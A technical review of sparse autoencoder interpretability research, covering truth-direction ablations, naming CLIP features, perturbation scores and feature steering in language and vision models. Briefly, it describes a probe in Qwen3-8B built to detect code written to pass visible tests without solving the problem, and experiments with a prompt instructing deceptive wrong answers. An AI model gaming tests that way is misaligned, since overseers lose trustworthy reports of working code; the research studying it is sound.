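The first-order formula from earlier shows what each selection leaves out. Take $c$ to have length 1, and split an atom into the part along the truth direction and a remainder, $u_j = s_j c + r_j$. Ablating the feature then changes the margin by about

$$-z_j\,\big(s_j\,(g\cdot c) + g\cdot r_j\big)$$

The alignment ranking uses only $s_j$. If an atom has a large $s_j$ but its feature rarely fires, ablating it removes little. Many features with a small $s_j$ and a large $z_j$ can together carry most of the truth signal. The mask uses the product $z_j s_j$, and it selected much more influential features without using the model's answers or gradients. So the truth direction was a good guide to the influential features once Tiwari and colleagues accounted for firing strength.

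Firing strength does not explain every difference in the table. Removing the most aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, against 5.7% for the features high in both rankings. It also moved the probe's reading about three times as much, but flipped half as many answers. Some of the most aligned features must therefore fire strongly, but much of what they add must lie in directions that hardly affect the margin, or their effects on it must partly cancel.

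Guo, Li and Chen give a similar example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Gemma-2-9B continued "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Yet the first ablation changed the activations four times as much. They picked this example after seeing their results, but they also measured the pattern across four combinations of model and SAE. Multiplying the gradient by the change that an ablation makes predicted the correct sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. A probe can score below 50% because it reads only the final token, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires earlier.

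The Gemma experiment did not test the obvious rule of selecting features by this product, $z_j\,(g\cdot u_j)$. Tiwari and colleagues write that features high in both rankings work because they are "both active and aligned", but neither ranking measures activity, and the correlation they report between the gradient ranking and average activation is only 0.07. Atoms near the truth direction may fire more often than other high-gradient atoms because activations vary along that direction, but this is a guess.

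### Does the shared set contain the direction's effect?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the shared set, the 16 features high in both rankings, recovers two-thirds of the truth direction's effect. It does recover two-thirds of the flips, but this doesn't show that the features work through the truth direction. Ablating them changes the probe's reading by only 5%, so most of their influence probably comes from the remainders $r_j$, which don't affect the reading.

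The flip rate rose to 26.9% with a larger shared set of 54 features and to 31% with 96, well above the 18.1% from removing the whole direction. It then fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the margin the other way. Both scores use absolute values, so a shared set can mix features that favour "True" with features that favour "False". The flip rate therefore can't be read as the set's share of a fixed total effect.

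Whether the probe's reading shifts in line with the model's answers also depends on which sets are compared. Tiwari and colleagues write that the shift in the reading "runs opposite to behavior", which is true of the most aligned features and the shared set. But the mask moved both the reading and the answers more than any other set of 16, and the rank correlation between the two changes over the five sets is 0.7.

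### Held-out statements and missing controls

In one test, Tiwari and colleagues computed the truth direction and both rankings on half of the statements and ran the ablations on the other half. They compared 28 shared features with 28 "probe-only" ones, the most aligned features outside the top of the gradient ranking. Ablating the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and ablating the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Without the split, the rates were 10.5% and 5.9%, with 23 features in each set. If we treat the held-out results as independent samples of 800, the gap of 3.7 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 6.7. The shared features probably have more influence, but the advantage is modest. Tiwari and colleagues did not repeat this test for the mask, which they had trained on the full set of activations.

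The random control is also easy to beat. In a sparse dictionary, most features are inactive on any given token, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. If 100 of the 16,384 features were active, for example, a random set of 16 would contain an active one only about a tenth of the time. A better control would ablate random active features and remove as much activation as the ablation being tested.

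Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used controls of this kind in five language models. They studied chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Ablating the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first clearly lowered the probability of the answer. Ablating random features that were active only in the direct answer had almost no effect, even when the ablations were equally large. But ablating the same number of features, chosen for having the strongest activations, had a slightly larger effect than ablating the shared ones.

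Given that last result, some of the mask's advantage in the Gemma experiment may come from choosing strongly active features, whatever their relation to truth. The experiment doesn't test this because it has no set chosen by activation alone. Wang and colleagues also found that similarity between two patterns of active features was a poor guide to influence in their setting. Above-median similarity raised the chance of an above-median effect only from 50% to 54%. This measure compares activations rather than atoms, so the finding is analogous to the cosine problem but not an instance of it.

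### Most flips go from "True" to "False"

The prompt asked for wrong answers, and ablating the shared features mostly made the model follow that deceptive instruction more closely instead of making it honest. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

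The imbalance arises partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, leaving only 90 answers that could flip to "True". Of the answers that could flip in each direction, 12.1% changed from "True" to "False" and 4.4% from "False" to "True", so some tendency towards "False" remains.

The model answered "True" to nearly everything, which also makes it harder to say what the experiment measured. A model that reliably inverted the truth would answer "False" to true statements. The influential features may carry information about whether a statement is true, or they may only make the word "True" more likely. Running the same ablations with a neutral prompt, or with the answer words swapped, would help to separate these possibilities.

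The effect also varied with the kind of statement. In a balanced sample of 840 statements, ablating the shared features flipped 8.1% of answers overall. The rate was 24.3% for affirmative statements about Spanish translations and 14.3% for negated statements about animal classes, but zero for affirmative statements about animal classes. An answer flips only when the margin crosses zero, so if the model is very confident on a category, the ablation can shift the margin without flipping any answers.

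These results all come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a second probe, in Qwen3-8B, that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of this probe's signal. Ablating the 50 features that a mask selected flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but 2.1% on the original activations. No choice of features could have tested this probe fairly, because most of its signal is missing from the dictionary.

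### History: decodable information and used information

The distinction between information a probe can decode and information a model uses is older than SAEs. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and found that a small neural network could learn these labels with 92.8% accuracy, almost as well as real parts of speech (97.3%), so a probe's success may reflect its own capacity to memorise. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the model uses what a probe finds. They repeatedly trained linear classifiers for a property and removed the directions the classifiers used, until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. In BERT, an early language model from Google, a probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information left word-prediction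 accuracy at 94%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut it to 12%, while removing as many random directions cut it to 56%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, showed that the original removal method also makes random changes to the activations, and that two newer methods are more targeted.

### Probes and interventions in other models

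Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what probes could read and what affected the answer in an image model they had trained to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement could change the answer even though probes read the count poorly. They tentatively suggest that by the final layers the model has already moved the count to the token from which it makes its prediction, so the probe finds a copy that the model no longer uses.

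In language models, the best direction for detecting truth is also not the best one for changing answers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models, from one resembling a classifier's weights to the difference of means. They set the steering strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best truth probe shifted the margin between true and false answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

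This result is consistent with the strong effect of removing $t_G$, which is a kind of average difference of means. But a general truth direction may not always be the best choice. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) steered a model with domain-specific truth directions and with one that applied across domains. The domain-specific directions increased the model's log-probability preference for correct answers by 0.05 on average, while the general one reduced it by 0.07.

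Probe training can also account for the later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted each probe to directions with a large effect on later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma.

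## Naming image features, and testing the names with edited photographs

Features can be named most directly in image models, because the concept direction can be the vector for a word. CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model, has an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and captions into a shared space. Training on batches of $N$ matching pairs raises the cosine similarity of each pair and lowers that of the other $N^2-N$ combinations. A researcher can then train an SAE on the image vectors and name each feature after the word whose vector is nearest to its atom.

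### The nearest word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, proposed this procedure. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP's 1,024-dimensional image vectors and used the 20,000 most frequent English words as their vocabulary. If $e_v$ is the text embedding of word $v$, scaled to length 1, the name of feature $j$ is

$$\text{name}(j) = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos(u_j, e_v)$$

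This search finds the nearest word for a given atom, rather than the nearest atom for a given concept as is usual, so every feature gets a name, however poor the fit. By the earlier chance formula, even a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.14 with the nearest of 20,000 random word vectors.

CLIP's own scores can't reveal a wrong name. CLIP classifies an image vector $x$ by comparing it with text embeddings, so the score for word $v$ is proportional to $x\cdot e_v$. Adding the atom at strength $\alpha$ changes the lead of the named word $v$ over any other word $w$ by an amount proportional to

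$$\alpha\,u_j\cdot(e_v - e_w)$$

This is never negative for positive $\alpha$, because $v$ is by definition the word with the largest $u_j\cdot e_v$. A large enough $\alpha$ therefore gives the named word the highest CLIP score in the vocabulary, and the same would happen if $u_j$ were a random direction. The name describes how the atom affects CLIP's word scores, but not which images activate the feature.

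Rao and colleagues instead asked 22 people to look at the 12 images that most strongly activated each of 15 features, and to rate whether the images shared a concept and whether the name fitted it. Five features came from the 2,000 with the highest cosines, five from the middle and five from the 2,000 with the lowest. The images were less consistent when the cosine was lower, and some features in the lowest group seemed to have no recognisable concept. The cosine is therefore informative about the name, but respondents saw only the images that activated each feature most strongly, so they could not notice if a feature failed to activate on most examples of its concept.

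Rao and colleagues give no error rate for names. The closest measure comes from a test on scene photographs labelled with 102 attributes, in which those attributes served as the vocabulary. For each photograph, they computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes both labelled and predicted divided by the number labelled or predicted. If a photograph has six labels and the method predicts six attributes, two of them correctly, the index is 2/10, or 20%. The named features averaged 18.3%. Comparing the photographs directly with the attribute words, without an SAE, gave only 22.0%, so most of the disagreement with the labels does not come from the naming.

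### The modality gap

CLIP compares images with text, but its image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space. Researchers call this offset the modality gap and disagree about its cause. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the explanations. One is that the two encoders' outputs start in different cones at random initialisation and training fails to bring them together. Another is that the gap is a local minimum of the training loss, as suggested by experiments in which moving the two groups of vectors closer increased the loss.

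A constant offset would not by itself produce a wrong name. Suppose every text embedding is the same vector $m$ plus a part $r_v$ that is specific to the word. Then

$$u_j\cdot e_v = u_j\cdot m + u_j\cdot r_v$$

The first term is the same for every word, so it changes the size of the cosine but not which word scores highest. Features get the wrong name when the difference between the image direction and the text direction varies from concept to concept.

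Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that the image and text directions for the same concept differ considerably. They trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings. For each of 65 object categories in COCO, a large set of labelled everyday scenes, they picked the image feature and the text feature whose activations best separated examples of the category from others. The decoder atoms of the two features had an average cosine similarity of 0.49. Pairs of image atoms from independently trained SAEs were closer than this, as were pairs of text atoms, so variation between training runs does not explain the whole difference.

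Suppose an atom points exactly in the image direction for umbrellas, and its cosine similarity is 0.49 with the text embedding of "umbrella" and 0.52 with that of "rain". The procedure would name the feature "rain", even though the SAE found the correct direction for umbrellas.

Subtracting the average gap is a risky fix. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) shows that shifting the embeddings along the gap raises the scores of some classes more than others, and that classification accuracy eventually falls even as the gap shrinks. The wording of the label also matters. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that CLIP's loss doesn't constrain the similarity between two texts, so two phrases with the same meaning can be equally close to an image but far from each other. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) suggests that this geometry may be why small rewordings can change CLIP's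 results.

If the SAE's training data includes both images and text, a well-named feature may also never fire on images. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such SAEs on CLIP and three similar models. Almost all the activation came from features that fired almost only on images or almost only on text, yet many of the atoms were almost perpendicular to the directions that separate images from text. The activation rule explains this. If captions consistently give a feature slightly higher encoder outputs than photographs do, the rule keeps the feature for captions and drops it for photographs. Such a feature would be read-inert for pictures of its own concept. Rao and colleagues avoided this problem by training on images alone.

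### Vocabulary and thresholds

The vocabulary limits how accurate a feature's name can be. Rao and colleagues found two features both named "bridge", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each feature was given the right one. When they instead removed "bridge", the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities that each have a famous bridge of the corresponding type. The second result is more worrying because there is no way to tell from the procedure that the right word is missing.

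Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to filter out weak names. They accepted a name only if its cosine exceeded 0.42 and was at least twice that of the next-best word, with one word per feature. The second condition resembles the clear lead that Cho and colleagues required of single-token features. Few names passed:

| SAE | Accepted names, 6,144 features | 12,288 features | 24,576 features |
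|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32 active | 216 (3.5%) | 197 (1.6%) | 203 (0.8%) |
| Matryoshka, more weight on coarse levels | 140 (2.3%) | 132 (1.1%) | 121 (0.5%) |
| ReLU, strongest penalty | 97 (1.6%) | 31 (0.3%) | 16 (0.1%) |
| ReLU, weakest penalty | 8 (0.1%) | 2 (0.02%) | 0 |

The other features don't all have wrong names, because the vocabulary contained near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A feature for blue things would fail the test because its second-best word is almost as close as its best. Still, quadrupling the dictionary increased the number of accepted names in only one of the nine SAE configurations that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, from 211 to 231. Larger SAEs therefore added few or no features that fit a single word.

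The threshold of 0.42 also depends on whether researchers subtract the SAE's learned offset $b_0$ from each word's embedding before the comparison, a choice unrelated to the features. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted it, the best cosines were only 0.15 to 0.2, close to the chance level of about 0.15 for this many atoms in 768 dimensions. When they left it in, matches that had scored about 0.2 scored about 0.5. More than 95% of words had the same best feature either way. A cosine of 0.5 between an atom and a word therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the offset was subtracted.

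The features vary between training runs. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs of 4,096 features on the same activations, and the best one-to-one pairing of atoms between runs had an average similarity of 0.16. For the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation, the average was 0.92. A name for a rarely active feature may still be accurate, but a second SAE might not contain that feature.

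### Matching by when a feature fires

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match a feature to a concept if the feature fires on images that people have labelled with that concept, without using atoms or text embeddings. The method therefore also works for DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, which has no text embeddings to compare with. Matching features this way fits the argument in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a direction alone does not specify a concept.

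The labels come from COCO, which has 80 object categories, and from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. Klotz and colleagues reduce each activation to on or off and use F1 to score how well it agrees with a label. Suppose five photographs show birds with striped breasts, and a feature fires on four photographs, including three of those five. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/5 and its F1 is 0.67.

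A concept may be spread over several features, so the method builds a small group of features for each concept. It picks the feature that agrees best with the labels, sets aside the images that feature covers, and looks for another that fits the remaining images. It stops when the F1 score no longer improves or the group reaches its maximum size, normally three. The group counts as active if any member fires. If a second feature in the example fires only on one of the two missed photographs, the group has a precision and recall of 4/5 and an F1 score of 0.80. The matching score is the average over all concepts, minus the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because larger dictionaries have more chances of a lucky match.

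These groups did better than single features across all the SAE types, which is evidence against assigning one atom to each concept. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute, half of the attributes used five or fewer.

The "any member" rule, though, suits only a concept that the SAE has divided into cases, such as striped breasts on sparrows and striped breasts on thrushes. Klotz and colleagues motivate the rule with a different example, in which a stripe feature and a belly feature together encode "striped belly". A group that is active when either fires would respond to every striped bird and every visible belly. Detecting a striped belly requires both features to fire at once, which is how *A Geometric View* combines features.

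### Changing one attribute in a photograph

A feature may agree with a label because it responds to something that merely accompanies the concept. In one TopK SAE, the four strongest examples for the feature matched to "sports ball" were tennis scenes, and one of them contained no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. The model changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, or removed one type of object from a COCO scene. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. People reviewed every scene pair but not every bird pair, and in a blind recheck they rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the classifier had passed.

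For each pair, let $a$ be 1 if the group for the added attribute is active and 0 if not, and let $r$ be the same for the removed attribute. With primes for the edited image, the pair contributes

$$(a' - a) - (r' - r)$$

The perturbation score, which Klotz and colleagues call TAPAScore, is the average over all pairs.

Suppose we edit a photograph of a bird to change its breast from solid to spotted, and that features A and B form the group for "spotted", while C and D form the group for "solid". In the original, only C and D fire. In the edited version, A starts to fire and C stops, but D continues.

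| | Original | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spotted" group (A or B) | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| "Solid" group (C or D) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pair contributes $1 - 0 = 1$. If D had also stopped firing, the pair would have contributed 2, the maximum. In the COCO pairs, the edit only removes an object, so the maximum is 1. The score uses only whether a feature is on or off, so a feature whose activation falls from 6 to 1 counts as unchanged.

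### Better matching without better responses

Klotz and colleagues compared four types of SAE with between 128 and 4,096 features. For SAEs trained on CLIP vectors, the two scores often changed differently as the dictionary grew:

| SAE type | Matching score, birds | Perturbation score, birds | Perturbation score, COCO scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in the larger dictionaries |
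| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the matching score | Falls in the larger dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score | Highest at 2,048, but lower overall than the other types |
| JumpReLU | Highest at 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

The TopK result on birds is the clearest warning, and it may have arisen because attributes in CUB correlate with species. A large dictionary has room for a feature that detects one spotted species, and this feature would agree well with the label "spotted". But it might keep firing after the edit, because the rest of the bird looks the same. The decline was milder for SAEs trained on DINOv2 vectors, so the decline depends on the image model as well as the dictionary.

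Across SAE types and sizes, the matching and perturbation scores were positively correlated on the bird images. On the COCO scenes, the correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features. The SAE with the best matching score may therefore not have the most responsive features. Each data point in these correlations is a whole SAE, so we can't infer from them whether better-matched features within one SAE respond better.

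The perturbation score did separate trained SAEs from untrained ones, which several common metrics failed to do. It was close to zero on both datasets for an untrained SAE and for random activations. A monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are to one another, barely differed between trained and untrained SAEs. CKNNA, which measures how well the SAE's activations preserve the neighbourhoods of the original vectors, was higher for the untrained SAE.

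A positive perturbation score doesn't mean that an edit affects only the intended features. In the appendix, Klotz and colleagues report that the groups for unedited attributes switched on or off 12% of the time for COCO scenes and 21% for birds, where the rate ranged from 18% for TopK to 24% for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They consider this low, but if the 21% covers all 312 bird attributes, about 65 groups change in a typical pair when only two should. Some of these changes are reasonable, since attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" may share a feature, and some edits are flawed. Random switching would cancel out in the score, so the score can still show that features respond in the right direction on average, but it is weak evidence that they respond selectively.

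### From reading a concept to affecting an output

Editing a photograph changes the input but not the SAE, so the test can show that a feature reads its concept or reveal that a match is read-inert. Neither of Klotz and colleagues' scores uses the decoder atom or anything computed after the SAE, so a feature with a perfect perturbation score could still be write-inert.

Rao and colleagues did intervene on named features, in a classifier they trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The classifier used ten features, and in its training photographs landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water. They sorted the features by name into birds ("sparrow", "gull") and other things ("forest", "beach"). Keeping only the bird features raised accuracy on mixed backgrounds from 82.8% to 89.4%, and removing them lowered it to 60.8%. The names were evidently good enough to separate birds from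 scenery. But the classifier takes the feature activations as input and never uses the atoms, so the experiment doesn't test whether an atom that matches a word has the effect the word suggests.

Zaigrajew and colleagues did intervene through the atoms. They increased the features named "bearded", "glasses" and "blonde", decoded the result into a CLIP vector, and gave it to a classifier that labels people male or female. Increasing "bearded" or "glasses" pushed the prediction towards "male", and increasing "blonde" pushed it towards "female". They illustrate this with one photograph of a woman and one of a man, so the example shows that named atoms can affect an output, but not how often they do.

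*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on the pictures that a diffusion model generates, scoring each edit with a ratio much like Bal's specificity. The ratio averaged 4.47 for "smiling" but only 1.06 for "big nose", where the edit changed the target hardly more than anything else. The features were selected by their weights in a linear map, trained to turn SAE activations into edits that produce the concept, rather than by cosine. The edits also add the map's learned directions instead of the features' decoder atoms, so the strong result for "smiling" does not show that adding those atoms would make a face smile.

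## Features labelled by what activates them: what steering and ablation show

Klotz and colleagues matched image features to concepts by when the features fire, and researchers usually label language-model features in a similar way. They collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and a person or a language model briefly describes what those passages share. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists many such descriptions. In the terms of *Steering LLMs?* (2026), such a label describes what the encoder detects, not what the decoder generates. It comes with evidence that the feature fires, which a cosine match lacks, but with no evidence about what the atom does.

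### A marker of failure that was not its cause

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, give a clear example of a good activation label that led to a wrong causal explanation. They tested GPT-2-small on 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model got 79.7% right. They encoded the activations with an SAE that had the same size and layer as the one in Bal's census, and looked for features that fired differently on failed prompts.

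Feature 17,491 was the strongest marker of failure. Its activation averaged 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Neuronpedia describes it as a feature for cryptographic keys. The prompts used eight objects, and the feature fired almost only when the object was "the keys". GPT-2-small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys, but on only 19 of the other 255.

This suggests that the encryption sense of "keys" disrupts the model's choice of name. If so, removing the feature should restore accuracy. But when Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated it at every token of the 45 prompts, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.

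They offer three explanations. The feature may be a by-product of reading "keys", several features may share the harmful effect, or the damage may occur at an earlier layer. The ablation rules out only the simplest explanation, that this one feature causes the failures at this layer. When they generated new prompts with other random seeds, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 was the top marker in only one of five runs. Several features evidently carry much the same signal, and which one ranks first depends on the sample of prompts.

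### Why activations do not determine effects

More activations and outputs from ordinary prompts would not necessarily have helped. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that such data generally do not determine an intervention's effect, because the intervention can move the activation vector in a direction in which it never varied across those prompts.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the second entry of the activation vector is zero on every prompt, and consider two possible versions of the later layers:

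$$F(x) = x_1 \qquad\qquad G(x) = x_1 - 5x_2$$

$F$ and $G$ give identical outputs on all the data, so every correlation, probe and activation label is the same for both. But adding one unit of the atom $(0.8, 0.6)$ raises $F$ by 0.8 and lowers $G$ by 2.2, so the data don't determine even the sign of the atom's effect.

The result is less restrictive when the prompts are more varied. Guo, Li and Chen compared prompts within groups of at most 11, whose activations can differ along at most ten directions, so almost all of a typical steering vector lay outside the span of the observed differences. A large corpus covers many more directions, but it still shows how the output varies when features change in the combinations found in text, whereas steering changes one feature without the others. In Guo, Li and Chen's experiments, the effects implied by linear probes were typically tens to hundreds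 of times larger than the first-order effects computed from gradients. The gradient-based effects closely tracked the results of small steering steps.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured what activates a feature separately from how it affects the output. They first normalised the feature's atom and multiplied it by the model's unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. This technique, the logit lens, skips all the layers between the SAE and the output. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the feature's token list, $\ell$.

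The input score measures whether the feature fires on those tokens. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature fired most strongly, taken from 20 to 100 sentences, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T\cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether steering promotes the same tokens. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, and computed

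$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The rank has little effect on the score. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so adjusting for rank lowers the probability of even a token ranked 100th by less than 0.1%. The score is therefore close to the probability that the best listed token comes next under strong steering.

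Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of each model, input scores were typically high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Most features scored near zero on at least one measure. A few scored high on both, but they give no count.

One feature at layer 8 of the smaller model has an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it did nothing at low strength and made the model write "school" over and over at high strength. A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

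The "primary" feature does affect the output. Its atom seems to carry the information that the current word is "primary", which later layers use to predict "school". Features with high scores on both measures often behaved the same way. For example, steering with one for "contact" produced "lenses". An atom with a low output score can therefore still have an effect, because the score only measures whether steering promotes the listed tokens. The score is also measured at a single, very high steering strength. In the examples of successful steering, the best factor was between 1.6 and 6. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examines whether decoder geometry can predict the strength a feature needs.

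### How much the output score improves steering

Arad and colleagues tested the output score as a filter by generating 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings and counting how many were on the feature's token list. The average was about 0.5–0.6 per text without a filter and 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with output scores above 0.9. Removing features at random made no difference. Part of the gain came from dropping early layers, since features from the later layers alone averaged about 0.8. The test is also partly circular, because the filter and the measure of success use the same list.

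AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is a more independent test. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how relevant it is to the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
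| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is roughly right relative to AxBench's own figures. But the gain over their unfiltered rerun is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods were tested on every concept. The filter identifies labels that are usable for steering, but it doesn't make the other labels usable.

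Later tests of the output-score filter gave conflicting results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that it beat using all features in three models, although a selector based on the change in token confidence did better. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared filters on 500 concept-feature pairs in Gemma-2-2B, varying the share of pairs kept. Its own filter scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter. If both percentages use the same measure, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

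What activates a feature can also be a good guide to its effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited camera images by turning a green light red or by adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and picked the SAE features whose activations changed most. Amplifying these features one at a time changed the car's braking in the expected direction, and a feature's response to the edit was consistently positively related to its effect. The type of output may explain some of the difference from language models. Braking is a single quantity, and red lights, stop signs and pedestrians are all reasons to brake, while a word can affect the text that follows in many ways.

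### One feature at several strengths

Researchers often check a label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this covers only one cell of a grid whose columns are steering strengths and whose rows are a single feature, several features together, and a random direction.

Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because its top passages contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They scaled its atom to length 1, multiplied it by a strength between −1,000 and 1,000, and added the result to the activation vector at every token. These vectors had an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts, so these are large changes. Each column of the table covers 96 answers to questions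 such as "Are you sentient?"

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged by a standard repetition detector | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Answers with intact wording | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

If the label described the atom's effect, adding more of the atom should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. The disclaimer rate fell whether the atom was added or subtracted. At +500, the model often adopted a contemplative voice, as in "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were intact, meaning that they repeated no five-word phrase and had a varied enough vocabulary. At +1,000, no answers were intact, so the 0% rate there mostly reflects broken text.

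The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with a similar disclaimer feature at −200, the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the share with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Nearly nine in ten answers stayed intact. Most answers therefore had both the "we" voice and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer. The atom clearly affects voice, which the label omits, but steering with it did not switch the model from one behaviour to another.

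The Qwen label may also have been poor to begin with. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the feature's four top passages to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, in two independent runs without mentioning the original label. Both of the resulting descriptions were about introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. The contemplative voice at +500 is roughly what one would expect from an introspection feature. But the new label didn't capture that the steered model used this voice for any topic, including recipes and car engines.

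The study doesn't show how common such changes are. Of two other Qwen features examined in detail, one responded as expected, with philosophical vocabulary rising from 0% of answers at −1,000 to 98.6% at +500. The other seemed to reverse at +1,000, but 88.9% of the answers at that setting were word loops or nonsense. An automated screen of 50 features found no further cases, but it also missed the original example because it only flagged features whose typical vocabulary became rarer, and the original feature's vocabulary became more common.

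### Measuring whether steered text is coherent

These results depend on distinguishing a new style from broken text. The standard detector that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used flags a text if it is very short, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats one character at least 21 times. It does not detect recycled phrases. In several Qwen settings it flagged nothing, although vocabulary diversity had fallen to between a third and a half of normal.

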